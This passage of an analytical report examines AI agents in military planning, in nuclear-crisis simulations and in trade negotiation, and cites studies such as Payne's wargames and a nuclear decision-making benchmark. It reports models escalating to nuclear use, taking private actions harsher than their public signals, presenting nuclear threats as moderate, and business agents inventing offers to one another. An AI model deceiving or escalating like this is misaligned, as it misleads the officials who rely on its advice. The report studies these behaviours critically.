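At the sixth step, the commander chooses, combines or rejects the options. An agent can answer questions such as how the plan changes if the boats arrive two hours late. To answer well, it needs the assumptions and discarded options from earlier steps, not just the final slides.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund expects the commander's role to shrink. In Ohlund's description, the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Ohlund calls this a human on the loop, but this report classes it as advice or approval because nothing happens until the person decides. The agent still chooses what the commander sees. Scale AI calls the danger "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that contain no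 error but still cut deliberation short or draw attention away from something important. A commander can guard against this by asking a few officers for their own options before looking at the agent's list.

The last step turns the choice into an order with five parts: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and control. An agent can draft all five and check them against each other, for example to ensure that fuel trucks and tanks don't need the same road at the same time. The agent needs the commander's final changes, including those made aloud in the briefing room. A wrong map reference in an issued order sends people to the wrong place, so an officer who has read the whole order should approve it before it goes out.

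### What armed forces already use

The most widely used American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage. It combines satellite images, radar, ship and flight tracks, and intelligence in one display, and picks out possible targets. Maven is a platform on which units can build and run agents. According to the Pentagon AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

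The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped to develop Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, whose history CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* reconstructs from interviews. Much of Maven's reputation rests on the claims that it can support 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of 2,000. Neither claim includes the share of recommendations that were correct, and people have little time to check them at 1,000 an hour. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that military leaders credit Maven with much faster strikes, but that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

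US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, used Maven for logistics during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that the command seated data specialists beside its operations staff, and that the specialists built about 33 apps in two weeks. One app searched diplomatic cables for news about access to bases and airspace. Another summarised the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours.

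The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that Transcom used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access, and used other tools to forecast demand for munitions and fill gaps in fuel data. About half of the roughly 33 apps remain in use. All these figures come from one Transcom official. Filling gaps in the data is risky because a planner may send aircraft to a base relying on a fuel figure that software estimated. The display should mark such estimates clearly.

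It makes sense to extend these systems to logistics, because logistics tasks are frequent and their results are soon visible. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that similar software could improve ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, which still follows a 72-hour cycle designed decades ago.

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the project named in its AI strategy. According to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting decisions. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners and that the first uses include predictive targeting.

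The Pentagon promises rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that the usual methods rely on a system staying as it was when tested, but an agent that remembers past work can change without an update. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as reliable performance on one kind of mission under stated conditions. DASH 3 measured performance of this kind. Agent Network, meant to serve several commands and many purposes, will need a separate case for each.

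Other countries have published much less about agents that draft plans. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. *The Agentic Coalition* urges NATO's European members to go further and adopt "living plans" that agents revise as new reports arrive. It proposes letting agents act in urgent but reversible matters, such as redirecting surveillance, and requiring a person's explicit authority for strikes and anything that might escalate a conflict. In coalition operations, agents would only make recommendations, because each country has its own legal rules. The paper's cases, including a crisis in the Baltic, are hypothetical.

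Ukraine has wartime experience with Delta, a system that combines drone footage and other reports on a shared map. Delta does part of what Maven does, but its shared map does not draft courses of action. The staff college wargame study says China's armed forces already use AI at scale for campaign planning, but it gives no evidence for this.

### Whether the aim is sound

All seven steps start from an aim that somebody else has set. The brigade does not ask whether the division should cross the river, nor does either ask whether the country should be at war. A course of action counts as valid if the available forces could carry it out and it would achieve the task. DASH 3 measured this kind of validity, which does not depend on whether the war is wise.

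Suppose a government wants to force its neighbour to negotiate and decides to seize the neighbour's second-largest city. An agent can work out how many troops that requires, where they should cross the border and how much fuel they will burn. Simulating the battle cannot show whether losing the city would make the neighbour negotiate or fight harder, because that is a political question. An agent that has been told to take the city may offer ten ways of doing so without raising the option of not attacking.

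Officials can ask an agent the larger question directly. It could list the assumptions that link the city to a negotiation, look for past wars in which similar assumptions failed, or argue the neighbour's case. But officials would have no score like DASH 3's 97% for judging how much to trust its answer. Some models have also been quick to escalate in simulated crises.

Planning can still show that achieving an aim would mean heavier losses than anyone expected. If ministers assumed 500 deaths and every course of action would lead to 5,000, the staff should tell them before asking the agent for another plan.

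## What models advise in military crises

A minister who makes every decision still depends on whoever draws up the options. Suppose a rival shells a border post and the minister asks for four possible responses. One AI agent lists a protest, sanctions, a strike on the guns and an attack on the rival's air bases. Another lists a private message, a ceasefire proposal, a protest and a strike on the guns. A minister who always picks the second-mildest option would impose sanctions in the first case and propose a ceasefire in the second.

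How a model describes its advice also matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons and some people want a nuclear strike in return. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons. It described this as a way to keep de-escalation possible, and wrote that non-nuclear responses might not convey how serious the situation was. A president who read only that description might think a nuclear threat was the moderate choice.

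Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover whether AI drafts the options those humans choose from. The nuclear security expert Tong Zhao points out in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that outsiders don't know how far armed forces already rely on AI advice in real decisions. The public evidence therefore comes from simulations.

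Two studies from 2024 started the debate. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a wargame and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, however, that peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

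### Payne's simulated crises

The most widely reported test is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns.

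On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and forecast the other side's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to the nuclear destruction of cities.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

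Payne reports that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games and that 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes, which target cities. The 95% figure may be somewhat too high because it counts a single battlefield strike and every action ranked above it, including two that are only threats.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases are listed under GPT-5.2, as 14% of its games, but each time GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for including these accidents in the totals for the models' behaviour. Payne explains the accidents in the text, but anyone who looks only at the totals will think GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

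Nuclear actions seldom made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in Payne's paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. After actions at or above the level of a battlefield strike, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

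The models often did something other than what they had announced. Actions matched signals about 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. At lower levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but at higher levels most were harsher than it had signaled. Nobody told the models to deceive, although asking separately for a signal and an action makes deception easy. An official who asks one model for both a press statement and a military plan should check that the two are consistent.

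No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

The rules partly explain why the models never made even a small concession in 21 games. On each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The scenarios also included warnings against backing down. In one, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader looked weak. Even so, a human leader who was losing might have tried a small concession at least once.

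### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win. In 11 of those 12, one side won outright with a five-point lead, often well before the deadline. The winners of the deadline games were very different from the winners of the other nine.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
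|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Without a deadline, it held back even while it was losing, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. In a contest over mining rights that ended on turn 15, it reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, so it launched one and won.

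GPT-5.2's opponents did not anticipate its shift from restraint to escalation. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude led by about four points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won outright. The result also shows how heavily the scoring rewarded threats, because a real government about to lose a territory could not count on winning it all back with one ultimatum.

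The sample is small enough that a gap at least as wide as GPT-5.2's would appear by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that survival required decisive nuclear action. In another, they were told that losing would mean the end of the regime and that all options must be considered. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models are too complex for researchers to isolate simple causes of this kind, and instead varies seven factors in a single decision about military intervention.

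The mining contest is better evidence that the deadline itself mattered, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even though nobody's survival was at stake. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike story in which nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back, but doesn't say how many there were. Running every story both with and without a deadline would settle the question with little extra work.

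### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models for single recommendations instead of having them play whole games, which let the researchers test far more variations. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American policy institute, and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from getting them.

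The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added or removed sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

| Model | Chose a nuclear threat | Chose nuclear use | All five runs agreed | Some runs nuclear, others not |
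|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

The first two columns show shares of answers, and the last two show shares of prompts. Nuclear threats and nuclear use made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisers that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal.

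All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model suggested a nuclear threat 40% of the time on a given prompt, and two officers each asked it once, there would be a 48% chance that only one of them would get that suggestion, and each might take the answer as conclusive.

The researchers shuffled the answer options in each of the five runs. Each of the five positions received between 17% and 23% of answers, so the order probably explains little of the disagreement. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

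The advice also varied by country. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be sound, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and an adviser to Pakistan should know that. But an analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next cannot tell from the benchmark whether the answer reflects North Korean policy or merely the way people write about North Korea.

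Adding pressure to the prompt had less effect. When the prompt described the situation as a threat to national survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option, nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

A model's advice in a crisis does not predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the others. GLM and Gemini rejected them about 70% of the time. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it in at least 99% of answers.

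### How much comes from the game

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent asked nine models for one move at the end of a game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win and that the other side could not retaliate.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
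|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory goes to whoever escalates more | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, but the game must end by a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Told to win, with no risk of retaliation | 93% to 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Asked to recommend a response, with no instruction to win | Under 0.01% of answers |

Payne's figures count games, each of which offered many chances to use a weapon, and they include actions made worse by accidents. The last two rows count single answers, so they are easier to compare. The same model launched almost always or almost never, depending on what the researchers asked of it. Headline figures for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons therefore depend at least as much on the test as on the model.

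The choice of model still matters. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. Opus and Sonnet come from the same company and generation, so a ministry can't judge one by testing the other.

Language mattered for some models. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the prompt was in Japanese. In the version where its side was already winning, with the rest of the prompt in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of cases when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, it launched in 40%. An instruction that seems to affect only the format of the analysis can therefore change the advice. Five of the nine models launched in most cases in every language.

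Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that escalation comes mainly from the goals a game sets. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side extra battlefield nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

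League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made their early games calmer than Payne's. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing one of these factors at a time.

If they are right about goals, that is only partly reassuring, because governments routinely give their staffs objectives such as settling a dispute on favourable terms. If that phrase makes an AI adviser far more aggressive, a ministry needs to know before it writes the instructions.

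*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting a defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where models can't read them. This explanation is compatible with the one about goals, since a model might have learned mostly coercive ways of winning and use them only when told to win.

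Fixed menus are another weakness, because a real adviser could suggest a deal or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. Their alternative on arms control was always conditional cooperation. Two experts compared the alternatives on all topics with what the same model usually chose from the menu, and for 70% of them at least one expert judged the two to be close. The menu probably distorts the arms-control results badly and the escalation results only a little.

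People also escalate in wargames. League and Dawson note that games push human players to act more than they would in reality. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that models are more aggressive than a group of officers would be. Lamparth and colleagues did make that comparison, but their models are now more than two years old and their game had no nuclear options.

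None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may give steadier advice, but Andon Labs' vending tests showed that a new version can behave worse than the last. Anyone who dismisses these studies as outdated has no published evidence to support using the newer models.

The inconsistency between runs is harder to dismiss than the amount of escalation, because it doesn't depend on whether a scenario is realistic or what the right answer is. If an adviser recommends a nuclear threat on one attempt and restraint on the next, with the same facts, at least one of the recommendations is partly due to chance. Deadlines occur in real crises as well as in games. Ultimatums expire, and enemy reinforcements arrive on a day that both sides can calculate.

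### Testing an adviser before a crisis

Panda and Reddie object mainly that games between models provide data on models, not on how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne's 95% therefore can't be used as a forecast of anything. But a ministry choosing an AI adviser wants data on models. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that agencies test models in this way before using them.

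Such a test can show that one version of a model, with one set of instructions, gives different advice when a deadline, a country's name or the language changes, but not which advice is right. In Payne's longer games, opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint every time. That restraint may appeal to anyone worried about nuclear war, but a real country with such an adviser might invite the attacks it was trying to avoid. Jensen and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as a ranking of which model is fit to advise.

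Another limitation of the published tests is that they have the model choose an action, whereas a military staff would normally have it draft a list of options for someone else to choose from. Payne's results don't show whether a model that never picks surrender would include a partial withdrawal in a list of six options or leave out every concession. A ministry could find out by requesting lists for the same crisis many times, counting how many include a concession or a proposal to wait, and checking whether the descriptions make those options sound like defeat.

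If a model's lists of options leave out concessions, its mandate can require at least one in every list, and an official can write the description. This precaution takes little effort and would help with human staffs too. It won't correct an adviser that misjudges how the enemy will respond, and Payne's models made their worst forecasts in the last turns before a deadline.

The ministry should also test the complete system, because the documents and tools connected to a model can change its advice. The test should include the officials who will use the system, since none of these experiments measured whether a person would have followed the model's recommendation. It should also set close deadlines, because that is when officials have the least time to question advice and when GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most.

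## Negotiating trade agreements between states

A government that wants a trade agreement gives its negotiators a mandate, studies the other side, exchanges offers, drafts the text, has lawyers review it, signs it and then must get it ratified at home. Governments already use AI to prepare for talks and compare the wording of treaties. There is no public record of a government letting an AI agent exchange offers with another state, so the evidence on that step comes from simulations, games and business.

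Suppose a country wants to sell more machine parts to its neighbour, and the neighbour wants a lower duty on its cheese in return.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

The negotiating mandate sets out what negotiators may ask for and what they may concede. Ministers agree on it after hearing from the industries that would gain or lose. An agent can estimate how cheaper foreign cheese would affect dairy farms in each district and list the legislators likely to object, but ministers have to decide how many of those legislators to defy.

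Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a negotiator as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, said he spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a *win-set*. Approval may be a vote in parliament or something informal, such as unions agreeing to cooperate.

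Suppose the cheese duty is now 30%. The home parliament would accept a duty as low as 10%, and the neighbour's parliament would accept any duty up to 15%, so a deal is possible anywhere from 10% to 15%. If dairy farmers persuade their parliament to insist on at least 13%, the range shrinks to between 13% and 15%, which suits them better. Weakness at home can therefore help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that parliament would never accept less. But if the farmers push the minimum to 16%, no deal is possible. India has used this kind of argument with the United States. A Reuters report in a digest from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said India was resisting American demands to open its farm and dairy markets because of a possible rural backlash.

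Nobody knows exactly where parliament's limit lies, which causes trouble for an agent with a single goal. Suppose a deal with a 10% cheese duty would add $300 million a year to exports of machine parts but has a 30% chance of ratification. A deal at 14% would add $200 million and has a 90% chance. The first is worth $90 million a year on average and the second $180 million. An agent told only to maximise exports will pick the first, because its goal leaves out the odds of ratification. The ministry could add those odds to the goal, but it would have to guess them, and they change as negotiators talk to legislators. An agent that talks only to the foreign government would leave out the domestic negotiation that made up half of Strauss's job.

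An agent can also resist pressure that its own government wants. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed, at its partners' demand, to extra fiscal stimulus (tax cuts or public spending to boost the economy) worth 1% of national output. Putnam found that officials in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's office and the economics ministry had already argued in private that more stimulus would be good for the country, but had little hope of overcoming opposition from the finance ministry and the central bank. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant until the end. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press them harder to cut US oil imports. An agent told to minimise concessions would have resisted the demands these officials were hoping for.

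Giving the agent several goals and a list of forbidden concessions would stop it from trading away the dairy industry, for example. But the list would be out of date as soon as a coalition partner changed its mind about which concessions were acceptable.

### Studying the other side

Before the talks, officials work out what the neighbour sells, what it has promised other countries and how it has defended its policies. This work is slow and takes a lot of reading, and most publicly documented government uses of AI help with it.

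The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) offers an online tool called the Trade Intelligence and Negotiation Adviser (TINA). A negotiator picks a partner country, and TINA shows what the two countries already trade, which agreements exist and which products might merit a request for lower tariffs. Bangladesh used it to prepare for free-trade talks with India, according to GovInsider's *UN’s AI tool helps countries win trade deals*. An update described in ESCAP's *Meet TINA3.0* added text analysis and estimates of the effects of tariff cuts. A companion tool, Legal TINA, searches and compares provisions in more than 500 trade agreements, as ESCAP staff explain in IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*. Both tools only give advice and leave every decision to the user. Nobody appears to have compared the agreements that countries reached with and without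 them.

Other agencies use general office software. USITC, a US agency that studies and investigates trade, lists uses such as summarising long reports and searching its own records. These uses are modest, but the volume of documents is an obstacle in large negotiations. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports on a panel at which Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, recalled negotiating a text on AI ethics among 193 countries. The text attracted 55,000 comments, and Ramos said AI could have helped to map each country's position.

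Models still make many mistakes when they sort trade texts. *A Computational Framework for Comparative Analysis of Free Trade Agreements* tested them on assigning 4,059 provisions from three Asian agreements to 11 policy categories. The best run scored 0.442 out of 1, with rare categories counting as much as common ones. An official who used such a system to find every provision on one topic could miss some and get others that don't belong.

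*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) tested six models on 1,170 real disputes from World Trade Organization (WTO) committees, where one member complains about another's trade rules, others may join in, and the accused member responds. The average dispute came up at about six meetings, and one came up at 52. For example, China complained in 2023 about an extra 40% tariff that Türkiye had put on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye first replied only that officials were discussing the matter. Six months later, it defended the tariff as protection for a young industry of strategic importance.

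When Banerjee and Dasgupta removed every country's name from the WTO minutes, the models still identified the responding country in 81% to 93% of disputes. They were about as accurate when only the responding country's name was removed, so they were probably relying on the rules and arguments at issue rather than the list of opponents. Some may also have been trained on the minutes, which the WTO publishes.

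All six models were better at identifying Western countries, a group in which the study includes Japan. With all names hidden, they identified 92% to 98% of Western respondents and 75% to 91% of the others. The European Union, which was the respondent in about a fifth of the disputes, accounts for only part of the gap. Banerjee and Dasgupta suggest that the models may have been trained on more text about Western countries. The test has no direct use in negotiation, because negotiators already know which country they are dealing with, but it suggests that a model's briefing on Kenya may be weaker than its briefing on Canada. A country that asks for a briefing because it knows too little may not notice the weakness.

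The models also had to say which groups of products a dispute was about. Nemotron 3 Ultra found the largest share of the correct groups, 75%, but 45% of the groups it listed were wrong. Matching product codes in two tariff schedules should be easier, because the codes are in the documents. Even so, a ministry should check a sample of an agent's matches before letting it work through thousands of codes.

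### Exchanging offers

In September 2026, the United States and China extended a truce over tariffs through talks between human negotiators. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met a team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's headquarters in New York. The two sides also discussed how to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents.

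According to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), the US and Chinese governments will jointly recommend lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way. An agent could search thousands of tariff lines for combinations that add up to $30 billion and show which regions each combination would hurt. Officials would then choose which to propose.

Amy Ritualo, the US State Department's acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that the department was exploring agents for high-volume work such as moving thousands of diplomats between posts. FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reports that agents may help to stress-test policies but will not make foreign policy decisions.

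The closest example to AI agents exchanging offers on behalf of states is a deal between two companies. In The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated and agreed on the price of a US Treasury security, and people then approved the trade. Microsoft had told its agent which terms were acceptable. BNY's software limited whom the agents could deal with and let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way.

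Governments could copy that last check, which would catch a misunderstanding before anyone signs. The rest is harder to copy because both sides can look up the market price of a Treasury security, but a lower cheese duty has no market price. The two companies also did not need a parliament's consent.

Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to study bargaining among several powers. Seven players try to control most of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, and their promises are not binding, so a player can offer support and then attack. In 2022, Meta's Cicero combined a language model with separate software for planning moves and competed successfully against people. Cicero showed that a machine could negotiate in this setting, but unlike trade talks, the game gives each player a single, fixed goal and no voters.

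*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined which tactics were associated with success in games between people. The researchers used a model to label messages for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more territory that game year, but the correlations were weak. The strongest were 0.24 for discussing concrete moves and 0.20 for building rapport. Using all the tactics together, the researchers' software correctly predicted whether a player would gain territory only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

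Success may also lead players to write more, because a player who is doing well has more allies to write to. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic. Li and colleagues found that models negotiate differently from people, and that training on human games makes them negotiate more like people. A trade ministry might not want an agent that negotiates like Diplomacy players, who can betray an ally on the last turn and never meet them again.

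States negotiate with each other repeatedly. After the Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before the United States kept its promise to free domestic oil prices. President Carter could have taken the benefit and done nothing, but Putnam argues that he kept the promise largely because breaking it would have done political and diplomatic damage. The agents that lied to each other in business negotiations had no such reason to be honest. If a ministry's agent invents a rival offer and the other side finds out, the country's negotiators will find it harder to be believed for years.

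Unenforceable promises may still make agents more predictable. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play simple ten-round games, some of which rewarded cheating a partner. When the models could send each other one sentence before each round, they changed their move between rounds 19% of the time, compared with 64% without messages. They also cooperated more. Two of the four models account for most of the effect, and all four are far smaller than anything a ministry would use in trade talks.

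### Drafting and legal review

Once the two sides agree in principle, they have to write the agreement down. ESCAP's *Legal TINA Resources* explains that the Legal TINA tool prompts negotiators for their priorities and helps them narrow down the wording of a provision. The tool also shows what the other country has signed before, which suggests what it might accept again.

An agent that relies on past texts can favour the countries that wrote them. Khorana and Mahate studied provisions on AI in trade agreements and found that a few "rule-makers" supply the templates while most countries are "rule-takers". An agent that recommends the most common wording will therefore often recommend a rule-maker's. That wording is familiar and has a good chance of being accepted, but the rule-maker wrote it to suit itself. A small country should also ask the agent for rarer versions and which countries got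 them.

In the last test in *TRADEVERSE*, models received the history of a dispute, including the latest complaint, and had to write the accused country's reply. Their replies were fluent and suitably diplomatic but shared little specific content with the real ones. On a measure of shared phrases that gives identical texts 100, the six models scored between 3 and 11. Five of the six did better with the full history than with the last meeting alone, so they made some use of the earlier exchanges.

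These scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because two diplomats can make the same argument in different words. Banerjee and Dasgupta also did not ask people to write replies for comparison. A real reply may announce a decision the government has made since the last meeting, such as delaying a new rule, which no model could know from the record. An agent drafting for a ministry would therefore need the latest decisions from officials. Otherwise, it might state a plausible position that the government has never taken, and the statement would go into the minutes.

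In legal review, lawyers check that definitions are consistent, that cross-references lead to the right article, that the new text does not contradict older treaties, and that the language versions match. An agent can do a first pass within hours and list the problems it finds, each of which a lawyer can check. It may miss some, so lawyers still have to read the clauses where a mistake would do the most harm.

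### Signature, ratification and delivery

Signing a trade agreement seldom completes it. In Putnam's account of ratification, a parliament can only accept or reject the text, because any amendment reopens the talks. He uses the term *involuntary defection* for cases where a parliament rejects a deal that the negotiators meant to keep. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Not every deal goes through a legislature. In Drovers' *Reciprocity and Balance*, a US official says that recent "reciprocal" trade agreements are binding and should not need action by Congress.

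Governments can also agree on a deal and then find that they meant different things. In July 2025, South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in the United States. By late October, the two governments were still arguing over whether South Korea had to pay it up front, according to AAEI (2025), an American association of exporters and importers.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries trading for five years to test whether the deals agents make have any value once countries carry them out. Once a year, countries can negotiate in pairs for up to 50 rounds, and each then decides separately whether to sign. Software converts each signed deal into a tariff or a share of trade and discards terms that break the rules. At the end of every quarter, it calculates what each country actually delivers. An index from 0 to 100 combines growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade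 balance, and how close each country comes to its import and export targets.

Deals affect countries that took no part in them. Suppose a country buys 50% of its cobalt from one supplier, 30% from a second and 20% from a third. It then agrees to raise the first supplier's share to 60%. The other two have to divide the remaining 40% in the same proportions as before:

New share = old share × (remaining share ÷ the others' old combined share)

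The second supplier's share falls to 30% × (40 ÷ 50) = 24%, and the third's falls to 16%. Both have lost sales because of a negotiation they did not attend, which gives them a reason to change their own demands the following year.

An exporter can also promise more than it can supply. If it can supply 100 units and has promised 80 to one buyer and 60 to another at equal priority, the simulation divides the 100 in proportion to the promises. The first buyer gets 100 × 80 ÷ 140, or about 57, and the second gets about 43. Each receives about 71% of what it was promised. A buyer's agent that checked only its own contract would not have detected the shortfall.

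Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of agent. The three that use a language model all ran on GPT-4o mini, which is now old.

| Agent | Talks that reached agreement | Economic index | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
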